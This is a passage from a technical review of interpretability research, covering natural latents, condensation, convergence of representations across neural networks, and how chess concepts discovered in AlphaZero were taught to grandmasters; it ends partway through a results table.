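Suppose Ada and Ben travel together to one of eight cities, picked at random from four countries with two cities each. Each sends home a postcard that names the city and has one of four stamps, which they choose independently. Someone who knows the city can learn nothing more about Ben's postcard from Ada's, a condition called mediation. The city also satisfies redundancy, because either postcard is enough to identify it. Since it meets both conditions, the city is a natural latent over the two postcards.

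In symbols, let X₁ and X₂ be the two parts of the world and Λ the latent. Mediation requires the parts to be independent given the latent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy requires each part to determine the latent, so H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the uncertainty left about the latent after seeing one part, must both be zero. Real concepts rarely meet the mediation and redundancy conditions perfectly, so each condition has an approximate form with an error measured in bits. The mediation error, ε_med, is how much information one part still gives about the other once the latent is known. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the most uncertainty about the latent that can remain, on average, after seeing only one part.

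| Possible latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| City | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| City and Ada's stamp | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The city is exactly the information the two postcards share. The country alone leaves some of it out, because both postcards also show which of the country's two cities Ada and Ben visited. The city plus Ada's stamp includes information that isn't shared, because you can't tell from Ben's postcard which of the four stamps Ada chose.

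### A biased coin

A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows how the approximate version works. The two parts are the first 500 and the last 500 of 1,000 flips. An observer who doesn't know the bias and sees 300 heads in the first half will expect about 300 in the second, so the halves carry information about each other. An observer who knows the bias is 0.6 learns nothing about the second half from the first. The bias therefore satisfies mediation exactly.

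The bias satisfies redundancy approximately. The proportion of heads in either half gives the bias to within about 0.022, which is one standard error, √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500). No finite number of flips can reveal the bias exactly. But if the only possible biases were 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, either half would identify 0.6 about 98% of the time.

If the observer has only three flips and treats each as a separate part, the bias is no longer a useful natural latent. The flips are still independent given the bias, but one flip reveals very little about the bias. When a reader asked whether three flips differ fundamentally from 1,000, Wentworth replied that they don't, but that the approximation is much worse with three. Grouping flips together improves the approximation, so whether something counts as a natural latent depends partly on how one divides the world into parts.

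### The theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two latents over the same parts. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ′ is approximately a function of Λ. With two parts, the bound is

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med is the error for Λ and ε_red is the error for Λ′. If both are zero, anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′ with certainty.

The exact version has a short proof. Redundancy means that one can calculate Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone and always get the same answer. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so the two answers are also independent given Λ. But two answers that always agree can be independent only if neither varies, so Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

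In the postcard example, the country has a mediation error of 1 bit and the city has no redundancy error. By the theorem, someone who knows the country can therefore have at most 1 bit of uncertainty about the city. The actual uncertainty is exactly 1 bit, since each country has two cities.

Wentworth and Lorell give an example with a coin. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads or tails, then flips it another 1,000 times. At the start, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The bias mediates between the two batches exactly. The majority result in the first batch is approximately redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority unless the bias is very close to 0.5. Someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the majority in the first. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most twice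 that uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits.

A natural latent satisfies both the mediation and redundancy conditions. By the theorem, every other mediating latent contains it, and it contains every other redundant latent, so it is the smallest mediating latent and the largest redundant one. Any two natural latents over the same parts therefore contain the same information, at least approximately.

### Translating between a person and a network

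This matters for interpretability because the theorem doesn't depend on how a mind works inside. Suppose a person and a network make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each uses a latent that mediates between those parts. If the person's latent is natural, it is a function of the network's latent, so in principle one can translate the network's state into the person's concept.

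Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. The network might memorise X₁ or X₂ and use that as its latent, because either one trivially mediates between the two. To be certain to translate in either case, a concept must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If the network had memorised Ada's postcard, one could recover the city from it but not Ben's stamp.

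The assumption about predictions is strong, since a marine biologist and a classifier trained on tiny photographs won't make the same predictions about sharks and dolphins. The two only have to agree about the chosen parts of the world, but they have to agree exactly. The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but not in this agreement. It also assumes that both divide the world into the same parts.

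The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a network has a separate concept of the city or uses one, since a network that had memorised Ada's postcard would satisfy it too. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about probes, where an outside classifier can decode a property that the network doesn't use. The network's latent matches the person's if it is natural too, but the theorem doesn't show that it will be natural.

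Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that minds will tend to use natural latents. A mind with limited memory has to pass information through bottlenecks, which favours the smallest latent that still allows good predictions. A mind that needs its conclusions to survive the loss of any one observation will prefer redundant information. Both pressures favour natural latents. This is plausible, but nobody has proved that training a network produces them.

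### From coins to dogs

Wentworth applies the theory to dogs by treating large random groups of dogs as the parts. Any group of about 1,000 gives a good estimate of dogs' general properties, including how many legs they usually have, whereas a single dog might have only three. Given those general properties, the dogs in one group reveal almost nothing more about the dogs in another. The general properties are therefore approximately a natural latent.

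Soares worried that definitions of this sort are circular. If the concept of a window is whatever one can infer about a window from all the others, one already needs the concept to know which objects to look at. Wentworth answers that clustering programs have the same circularity but still work. A program can start with a guess at which animals belong together, calculate the average of each group, reassign every animal to the group with the nearest average, and repeat until nothing changes. Although the groups and averages depend on each other, the process usually settles on one of a small number of solutions.

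The program still needs someone to choose which properties to measure. Wentworth expects that the choice usually won't matter much, because dogs form a cluster whether one looks at their DNA, their faces or their barks. But sometimes it will matter, as it did for the penguins in the first section, which the zoologist grouped by ancestry and the zookeeper by flight.

Another commenter pointed out that one can't tell from any single atom in a dog that it belongs to a dog and not a cat. Wentworth agreed that requiring every part to determine the latent is too strict for most everyday concepts. Requiring only that the latent can be recovered when any one part is missing is too loose, because one could remove far more than a single atom and still recognise the dog. (With only two parts, the two requirements are the same.) He would like a condition based on recognising the dog from most random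 samples of, say, 2% of its atoms. The obvious version fails because information can be encoded so that it is recoverable from any 2% of the parts, but a smaller sample gives no information about it.

### Attempts to use the theory on neural networks

In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months applying the theory to an image editor, which would find natural latents inside a standard image generator and let people change them. If natural latents match human concepts, each change should alter one recognisable thing, such as the position of one person's head. They took the quickest route at every step, hoping that the theory would either work straight away or fail in an informative way. It did neither, and they came to regard the project as a major mistake.

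Wentworth had earlier reported good results from a similar experiment on a small network for handwritten digits. He later explained that the two experiments had gone about equally well, but that he judged the later one by a higher standard. In the earlier one, it was enough to change anything in the image in a natural-looking way. The two researchers also spent several weeks trying to apply natural latents to fluid flow, where a good theory might let simulations run with much less computation, but they had nothing notable to report by the end of 2024. By then they were working on another project with an image generator.

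The failure of a rushed project isn't strong evidence against the theory. But Wentworth has described the natural abstraction hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and these experiments didn't adequately test it. Chan, Lang and Jenner had already found it worrying in 2023 that nobody had run a major experiment, even though Wentworth had developed the theory to make such experiments possible. He replied that he ran experiments when they helped him find the right answers, and that he wasn't yet trying to convince others.

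Wentworth prefers image generators to language models because he wants to learn how networks represent the physical world, and text consists of symbols that people have already abstracted from it. One commenter countered that text should be easier to interpret because it is much cleaner than a grid of coloured dots and corresponds more directly to concepts that people understand. Wentworth replied that the steps from raw observations to those concepts are among the main things he wants to understand. Image generators also provide a fairer test of whether a category is natural, since a language model might learn the category "dog" because people wrote its training data, even if the category weren't natural.

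### What the theory still lacks

By the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had shifted their main effort away from natural latents. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes natural latents as a foothold and lists problems they don't solve. The theory can identify what information a good summary must contain, but not what form the summary should take. For a gas, it might pick out pressure, volume and temperature as the variables that matter, but not the law that connects them. It also doesn't provide an efficient way to go from a summary back to a realistic arrangement of the small parts, such as the molecules in one corner of a box of gas.

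Wentworth also wants to know why people so often describe complicated systems with diagrams of boxes and connecting lines, as in electronic circuits. If the reason is the structure of the world itself, a theory of abstraction should make it possible to prove this. A commenter suggested that the reason is human limitations. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98 °C instead of −96 °C, because it would need far too many arrows for anyone to follow. On this view, diagrams seem universal because people don't try to draw systems that are hard to diagram, and a mind with a better memory might use something quite different.

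All these problems concern the world, a focus Wentworth and Lorell call the territory-first approach. They have made less progress on a mind-first approach, which would start from trained networks. They want to find general rules for how patterns in training data end up in a network's weights. Researchers could then examine a network to learn which abstractions the world contains, without guessing them beforehand. The update describes this area as wide open.

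### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat has developed another mathematical theory of shared concepts, called condensation. It starts from the problem of organising information so that it is easy to use later. One stores information in separate entries and labels each entry with the observations it helps to describe. To answer a question about some of the observations, one must read every entry labelled with any of them. A good condensation keeps the amount of reading close to the minimum for every possible question.

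Both postcards contain the same 3 bits of information about the city, and each contains 2 bits about its own stamp. If everything is stored in one entry, someone who only wants to know about Ada's postcard has to read all 7 bits. If each postcard has its own complete record, that person reads only 5 bits, but someone who wants to know about both postcards has to read 10, because the city is recorded twice. If the city and each stamp have separate entries, it takes 5 bits to describe Ada's postcard and 7 to describe both, which no arrangement can improve on, and the entry for the city is the natural latent.

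Eisenstat proved that if two condensations of the same observations are both close to ideal, their entries approximately correspond. Like Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, this is a reason to expect that two well-organised minds could understand each other. Condensation also deals directly with information that only some observations share. Suppose a third friend, Cleo, went to the same country but picked one of its two cities at random. One entry would record the country, which all three postcards share, and another would record the city Ada and Ben visited, which only their postcards share.

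### Whether information is enough

Two minds can have the same information and still be unable to translate it in practice. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a code that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who has only the coded version of a message has all the information in it but can't use it. A theorem about information therefore can't guarantee that one mind's concepts will be recognisable to another. Sutter and colleagues found a similar problem with algorithms, where a match means little if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. Wentworth completely agreed with Chan, Lang and Jenner's criticism in 2023 and said he was working on the problem. In 2025, his list of unsolved problems still included the form that summaries should take.

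Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that the results depend on which variables one starts with. Suppose two particles are either both near +10 or both near −10, and each wobbles slightly and independently. One can tell which side they are on from either particle's position, so this information is redundant. But a physicist could describe the same system by the particles' midpoint and the distance between them. Then only the midpoint indicates the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

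Wentworth replied that the world has a preferred set of variables, because things mostly affect what is near them. On this view, combining distant places into one variable would be odd, and the way each place is described separately doesn't change the result. The reviewers were not fully persuaded, since physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass. Wentworth's answer seems reasonable for objects in space, but it is harder to apply inside a neural network. One neuron can connect to every neuron in the next layer, so there may be no obvious sense in which two neurons are close together.

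The older results also had the weakness of applying only to infinitely large systems. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy, so most useful concepts exist only at limited distances. Soares spent a long time trying to apply one of the theorems to windows before learning that it needed infinitely many variables, and objected that there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth later acknowledged underestimating how hard it would be to extend the results to finite cases. Natural latents largely solved this problem, because their error terms apply to finite systems such as 1,000 coin flips.

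He also withdrew a claim that the theory had basically proved the world has low-dimensional summaries. The theorems don't establish how short a summary will be, and a natural latent may not exist for a given set of parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner add that no theorem shows that minds converge or that their concepts form a discrete set. In a later comment, one of the three stood by these criticisms.

### Concepts that depend on the mind

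If there are too many natural latents, two minds might still choose different ones. One commenter observed that if "dog" is a natural latent, then so is "grey dog with three legs", for the right set of dogs. No mind could learn every such combination, and the theory doesn't predict which ones it will learn. Soares expects that any definition loose enough to include windows will include many other abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals will determine which it uses. Another commenter pointed out that if "good" is a natural abstraction, so is "seems good but is actually bad". Researchers would still have to tell the two apart inside a network, which is the difficulty with Nina's program in the section on truth.

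A commenter on the 2025 update argues that concepts such as love, humour and perhaps consciousness depend on the kind of mind that has them. Energy may be a useful concept for anyone who studies a gas, but "funny" may be natural only for creatures that laugh. This would be a serious problem for Wentworth's plan, which relies on finding an AI's internal concept of what people want.

Wentworth's view of laws suggests a partial answer. People invent laws and can change them, but an alien studying a country couldn't change its laws by thinking about them differently. Many people, police officers and courts follow the same laws, so information about those laws is redundant across them, and the alien would need it to predict what they do. Similarly, a network that has to predict when people will laugh needs information about what people find funny, even if it finds nothing funny itself.

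That would give the network a concept of what amuses people now. The commenter's deeper worry is how people's values would develop if they became wiser and thought about those values for much longer. That development may depend on the details of human minds, and a network could predict today's behaviour very well without representing it.

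## Whether different networks arrive at the same representations

Wentworth hopes that different minds will share their abstractions, and researchers can test this on networks without first identifying any particular concept. If two networks with different designs and training data arrange the same things in the same way, the cause may be the structure of the world rather than something specific to either network. The shared arrangement would then be a good candidate for the right abstraction. Researchers who had found a concept in one network would also know roughly what to look for in others.

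### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known version of this idea is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, photographs and text are the shadows, and networks increasingly represent the reality that produced them.

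The researchers first compared 78 image networks. For each of 1,000 photographs, they found the ten others that one network placed closest to it, then counted how many of those were also among a second network's ten closest. Networks that did well on more of 19 standard image tasks agreed with each other more than weak networks did.

Huh and colleagues also compared image networks with language models, which share no inputs. They gave the image networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, then checked how often a picture's nearest neighbours in an image network matched its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models agreed more with the image networks, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major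 difference in representation.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks might converge on the same representations. Fewer representations work for a network that must do many tasks than for a network that does one. A larger network is more likely to be able to learn the best representation. Training also favours simple solutions, so even a huge network is unlikely to learn a needlessly complicated one.

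"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" does not predict convergence everywhere. A caption can't convey all of what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a statement like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a photograph. Agreement between language models and image networks rose when the captions were more detailed, as one would expect if missing information had been limiting it.

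### Two kinds of similarity score

Researchers can't compare two networks' activations number by number, because the fifth neuron in one has nothing to do with the fifth neuron in the other. They compare relationships among the inputs instead. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this for the overall geometry. For each network, one makes a table of how similar every input's activation is to every other's, after subtracting the average activation. CKA measures how well the two tables, K and L, match:

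CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score that Huh and colleagues mainly used, mutual nearest neighbours, ignores most of the table. It is the average share of each input's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common. Suppose two networks place six things at these positions along a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Van | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
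| Second network | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

With k = 1, the score is 1, because each item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. With k = 2, the cat's neighbours are the dog and the car in the first network but the dog and the apple in the second, so one of the two matches. The other five items also keep one of their two neighbours, so the score is 0.5. CKA is only about 0.25, because animals are closer to vehicles than to fruit in the first network, and the reverse is true in the second.

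Huh and colleagues tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They argued that CKA is too strict, since the exact similarity between two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

Two unrelated networks would share some neighbours by luck. With n inputs, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), which in the example is 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.4 for k = 2, so the score of 0.5 is barely better than chance. For ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, chance is about 0.01, so a score of 0.16 is low but clearly not due to luck.

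### Removing agreement that arises by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA has a much higher chance level, which rises with the width of the layers. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated activations are nearly at right angles. Each input in a very wide layer may then look similar to itself and to almost nothing else, so any two such layers produce nearly the same table of similarities. For n inputs whose activations are random numbers in d dimensions, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.89 for 8,192. The effect is smaller for real activations because they vary in fewer independent ways than random numbers.

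Greater depth can also raise the reported similarity between two networks. Nobody knows in advance which of their layers should correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 noisy scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144. Larger networks tend to be both wider and deeper, so both effects can look like convergence with size.

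Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling. They keep the pictures in order, shuffle the captions so that the pairs no longer match, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they take as a threshold τ the score that only 5% of the results exceed. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

A CKA of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.50 falls to 0.10, while a neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.14.

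Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and image models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions as the original study. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with image models on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge only on which inputs are near each other.

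This claim is weaker than the original, but most of the original evidence still holds, because Huh and colleagues' main results came from neighbour overlap. The correction weakens claims about overall geometry more.

### Whether only local structure is shared

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the calibration but questions the conclusion. CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA covers the whole data set and depends on numerical similarities, while neighbour overlap covers only close neighbours and depends only on which inputs they are. If one score survives calibration and the other doesn't, either difference could be the reason.

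To separate them, You and colleagues needed a score that covers the whole data set without using distances. They connected all the inputs in each network with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins them all with the shortest total length, and counted the links the two trees share. In the example with six things, both trees link the cat to the dog, the car to the van and the apple to the pear. The first network's tree also links the dog to the car and the van to the apple, while the second's links the dog to the apple and the pear to the car. Three of the five links match, so the score is 0.6.

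Tree overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs of models on the same kind of data as before, and it generally rose with model size. It also correlated almost perfectly with neighbour overlap (0.968). You et al. then made both scores stricter by giving less credit for a shared link if its length differed between the two networks. The table shows how much of each original score remained.

| Strictness (τ) | Credit when lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
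|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

(This τ is unrelated to the threshold in the calibration formula.) Scores had to fall as the rule got stricter, but their rise with model size also faded at both scales, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which things are related, locally and globally, but much less on exact distances.

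The two studies reach the same conclusion about distances but not about scale. The case for global agreement is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, so two trees can overlap a lot even if the networks arrange the larger groups differently, as in the example. The distance rule is also very strict, since the neighbour column is roughly what one would get if the two networks' distances differed by about 16% on average, which many people would call similar. But distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be alike anyway, so this similarity may not mean much either.

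What counts as "local" also depends on the size of the collection. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and a picture of a car may count as a neighbour only because the collection has nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million, while the overlap between models that took the same kind of input stayed stable. With more pictures available, the image network could find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car, so their neighbours were both sensible but didn't match.

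When Koepke and colleagues compared the closest 1% of neighbours, so that the number grew with the collection, the overlap held steady. They conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organise the things within each category differently. If so, the agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local is coarse. This also fits the tree result, since broad categories would affect both scores. Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between a language model's strength and its agreement with image networks levels off for recent models, which the original hypothesis didn't predict.

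### From agreement to correctness

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that networks had found the right abstractions. Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for what they might be converging on. They consider networks that learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. Under idealised conditions, the similarity between two activations approaches the pointwise mutual information (plus a constant):

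PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If cats appear in 1% of scenes, sofas in 2%, and both in 0.1%, cats and sofas occur together five times as often as they would by chance. An image network and a language model would end up with the same ratios for such pairs if every scene had exactly one picture and one caption.

Both networks learn from the scenes in their training data. If people mostly photograph their cats indoors, both will learn a strong link between cats and sofas, which reflects where people take photographs as well as where cats spend time. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence for convergence but similarly argues that, in the mathematics, representations converge to a statistic about which things occur together, and that the Platonic reality is an added interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the probability distribution over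 events in the world isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that scores based on statistical similarity can't show what a shared representation is about. For example, two networks trained to predict which animals will escape from a roofless enclosure might group the animals identically, but a researcher couldn't tell from this whether their shared concept was "bird" or "flies".

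A forum post from February 2026, *An Ontology of Representations Limits of Universality*, gives a more ordinary explanation for convergence, which is that current models learn from photographs people took and text people wrote. Cameras record the wavelengths human eyes can see, and people decide what is worth photographing or describing. An image network and a language model both learn about cars because people photograph cars and write about them. On this account, networks converge on representations of the world at a human scale, as people record it, and models trained on quantum simulations or cosmological data might converge on quite different ones.

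If networks arrive at the same representations, the reason they do so affects whether future AI systems will keep using concepts people can recognise. If any capable learner would form those concepts because of how the world is, they should survive a change of training data, but if they come from human data, they may last only as long as developers keep training on it.

A defender of convergence can reply that training on everything at once, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, would remove the human bias. The post answers that people also built those instruments and chose what to measure with them. It adds that physicists use different concepts at different scales, and that these don't always fit together smoothly. The first answer is too broad, because every learner gets its data through some instrument. If that alone disqualified the data, no experiment could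 count for or against convergence. The human-bias explanation is more useful as a prediction that agreement between models should depend on how much their training data have in common.

### Models trained on other kinds of data

Scientific models allow a partial test, because much of their data comes from simulations and instruments rather than everyday photographs. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of symbols, while others use its atoms' positions in space. Agreement between these two kinds was higher than the best scores Huh and colleagues had found between language and vision models. Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate a model was, the more its representations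 resembled those of the most accurate one. The researchers used up to 50,000 structures and only one layer per model, so the biases that Gröger and colleagues identified should have little effect.

So human culture can't be the whole explanation, but shared training data still mattered a great deal. On familiar materials, models with different designs trained on the same data resembled each other more than models with the same design trained on different data.

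The results on unfamiliar molecules show why agreement between models should not be treated as a sign of accuracy. Nearly all the models did badly on these molecules, yet their representations contained almost the same information. They were similar because they had the same gaps, lacking much of what was needed to describe the molecules accurately. A researcher who looked only at the similarity scores could have mistaken this for convergence on an accurate representation.

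Astronomy provides a test with two very different kinds of data about the same objects. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) compares image networks with Specformer, a model trained on galaxies' spectra, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. Neither Specformer nor the image networks had been trained on the other's kind of data. The paper also measures how accurately a linear probe could read a galaxy's mass, rate of star formation and redshift (the stretching of its light, which indicates distance) from each image network. Networks with higher probe accuracy matched Specformer more closely in which galaxies they represented as neighbours, even after calibration.

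This is hard to explain by how people frame photographs or choose their words. However, the evidence for convergence is incomplete. In the DINOv3 family of image networks, agreement tended to fall as the networks grew, and the researchers left that family out of their later tests, including the comparison with Specformer.

A reader of the February post reported that a method for learning which items occur near each other worked on both text and gene expression data, and found links that ordinary similarity scores missed. This suggests that the method is useful for both kinds of data, but it doesn't show that a model of text and a model of genes learn the same representation.

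*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan et al., 2026) tested whether agreement about neighbours is enough for a probe to transfer, using 36 models and matched observations of the same galaxies from different telescopes. Agreement was above chance in all 139 comparisons, although larger models didn't agree more. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict redshift from one telescope's images and applied them to the other's. The probes explained about half the variance in redshift on images from the same telescope (mean R² of 0.503), but every probe did worse than guessing the average redshift on images from the other telescope (median R² of −1.43).

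Both results can be true because neighbours don't depend on direction. If someone turns a map upside down, every town keeps the same neighbours, but a traveller who assumes north is at the top will go the wrong way. Duraphe and colleagues deliberately didn't let the probes adjust to the second telescope, so the probes' failure doesn't mean the information was missing. A fitted translation between the two sets of activations might recover it. But a researcher who finds a direction for a concept in one network can't assume the same direction will work in another, even if the same things are neighbours in both.

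## AlphaZero's chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Many of the networks in those comparisons learned from pictures people took or text people wrote, so human choices could explain part of what the networks share. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Any human chess concepts found inside it probably come from the game itself. AlphaZero also plays better than any person, so it may use concepts that no person has.

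AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. The search program uses these outputs to explore continuations and choose a move.

### Known concepts in a self-taught player

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for familiar chess concepts. They wrote 116 concepts and took others from the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, uses to evaluate positions. For each concept, they trained a separate linear probe for every layer at many stages of AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

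The probes detected many of the concepts, including whether a player is in check and whether the opponent threatens immediate checkmate. Their accuracy was often low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from the number of each kind of piece, and the weight for each piece settled close to its traditional chess value. So a network can acquire human-like concepts without human data, at least in a game with fixed rules.

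The researchers examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, usually partway through an exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for an unfinished exchange, because Stockfish's search plays it out, but AlphaZero's network apparently does. The preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), adds that even an accurate probe may have found a different property that happens to agree with the human concept.

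Probes need labelled examples, so they can only detect concepts that researchers have already listed. McGrath and colleagues suspected that their list left a lot out. Probe accuracy for most concepts levelled off or fell in the later layers, and when the researchers split the activations into parts without using labels, they couldn't explain most of the parts in those layers.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in another network, which plays at grandmaster level. Probes for human concepts were up to 85% accurate in its early layers but only 50–65% accurate in deeper ones. This drop doesn't prove that unfamiliar concepts replace human ones, because a network may discard a human concept after using it or store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

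### Extracting a concept from better and worse lines

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used AlphaZero's preferences instead of human labels. From a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and many worse ones. The researchers reasoned that if a concept leads AlphaZero to prefer a line, the concept should be more strongly present along that line than along a worse one.

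They represent a concept as a vector v, a list with one number for each neuron in a layer. Let z⁺ be the activation at some step of the preferred line and z⁻ the activation at the same step of a worse line. They look for the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

An invented layer with three neurons shows how this works.

| | Preferred line | Worse line |
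|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 2) |
| After two moves | (4, 3, 1) | (2, 1, 3) |

The first neuron is higher on the preferred line both times. The second is lower after one move, and the third is lower after two. The vector (1, 0, 0) therefore meets both conditions. So does (1, 0.5, 0), but its absolute values have a larger sum. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version has to exclude it. For plans that aim to prevent something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

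The AlphaZero layers the researchers searched have 16,384 neurons, while a few lines of play give far fewer conditions, so many vectors would satisfy them all. To narrow the choice, the researchers added conditions from worse lines that branch off later in the preferred line. They also left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since it might have chosen between those arbitrarily.

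A forum post, *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, connects this approach to earlier work on contrast pairs, including Contrast-Consistent Search, which sometimes found an irrelevant word instead of truth. The chess method has a similar weakness. A better line may differ from a worse one in several ways, and we can't tell from the inequality which difference led to the move.

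### Teachable concepts and new ones

Many of the vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only concepts that they could teach to another network. For each vector, they collected example positions, called prototypes. At every step of AlphaZero's preferred line from a prototype, the concept scores at least as high as at the same step of a worse line. They split the prototypes at random into training and test sets.

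The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. The researchers chose the latest version that picked the same move as the finished AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the finished AlphaZero's move probabilities on the training positions, then measured how often the two picked the same move on the test positions. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

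Students trained on prototypes improved much more on new examples of the concept than students trained on random positions. In 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. But they also improved more than the other students on random positions, so part of this gain may have come from the prototypes being better training for chess in general. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

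To find concepts that were new to people, the researchers used positions where the finished AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version disagreed about the best move. They also ran positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network. In layer 19, the activations for AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set's main directions. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error than the human ones, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts would pass both tests.

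The novelty test compares AlphaZero's games with human games, so it doesn't directly measure what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in human play, perhaps because opponents avoid the positions where it works. A concept can also pass the test when AlphaZero's games describe it only slightly better than human games do.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, all among the world's strongest players. Kramnik, a former world champion, had also worked on the earlier probing study.

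Each player received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four per concept in each phase. In the first phase, players chose moves without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. They worked at home, with two hours for each set of puzzles and one hour for study. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments showed incorrect reasoning.

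| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
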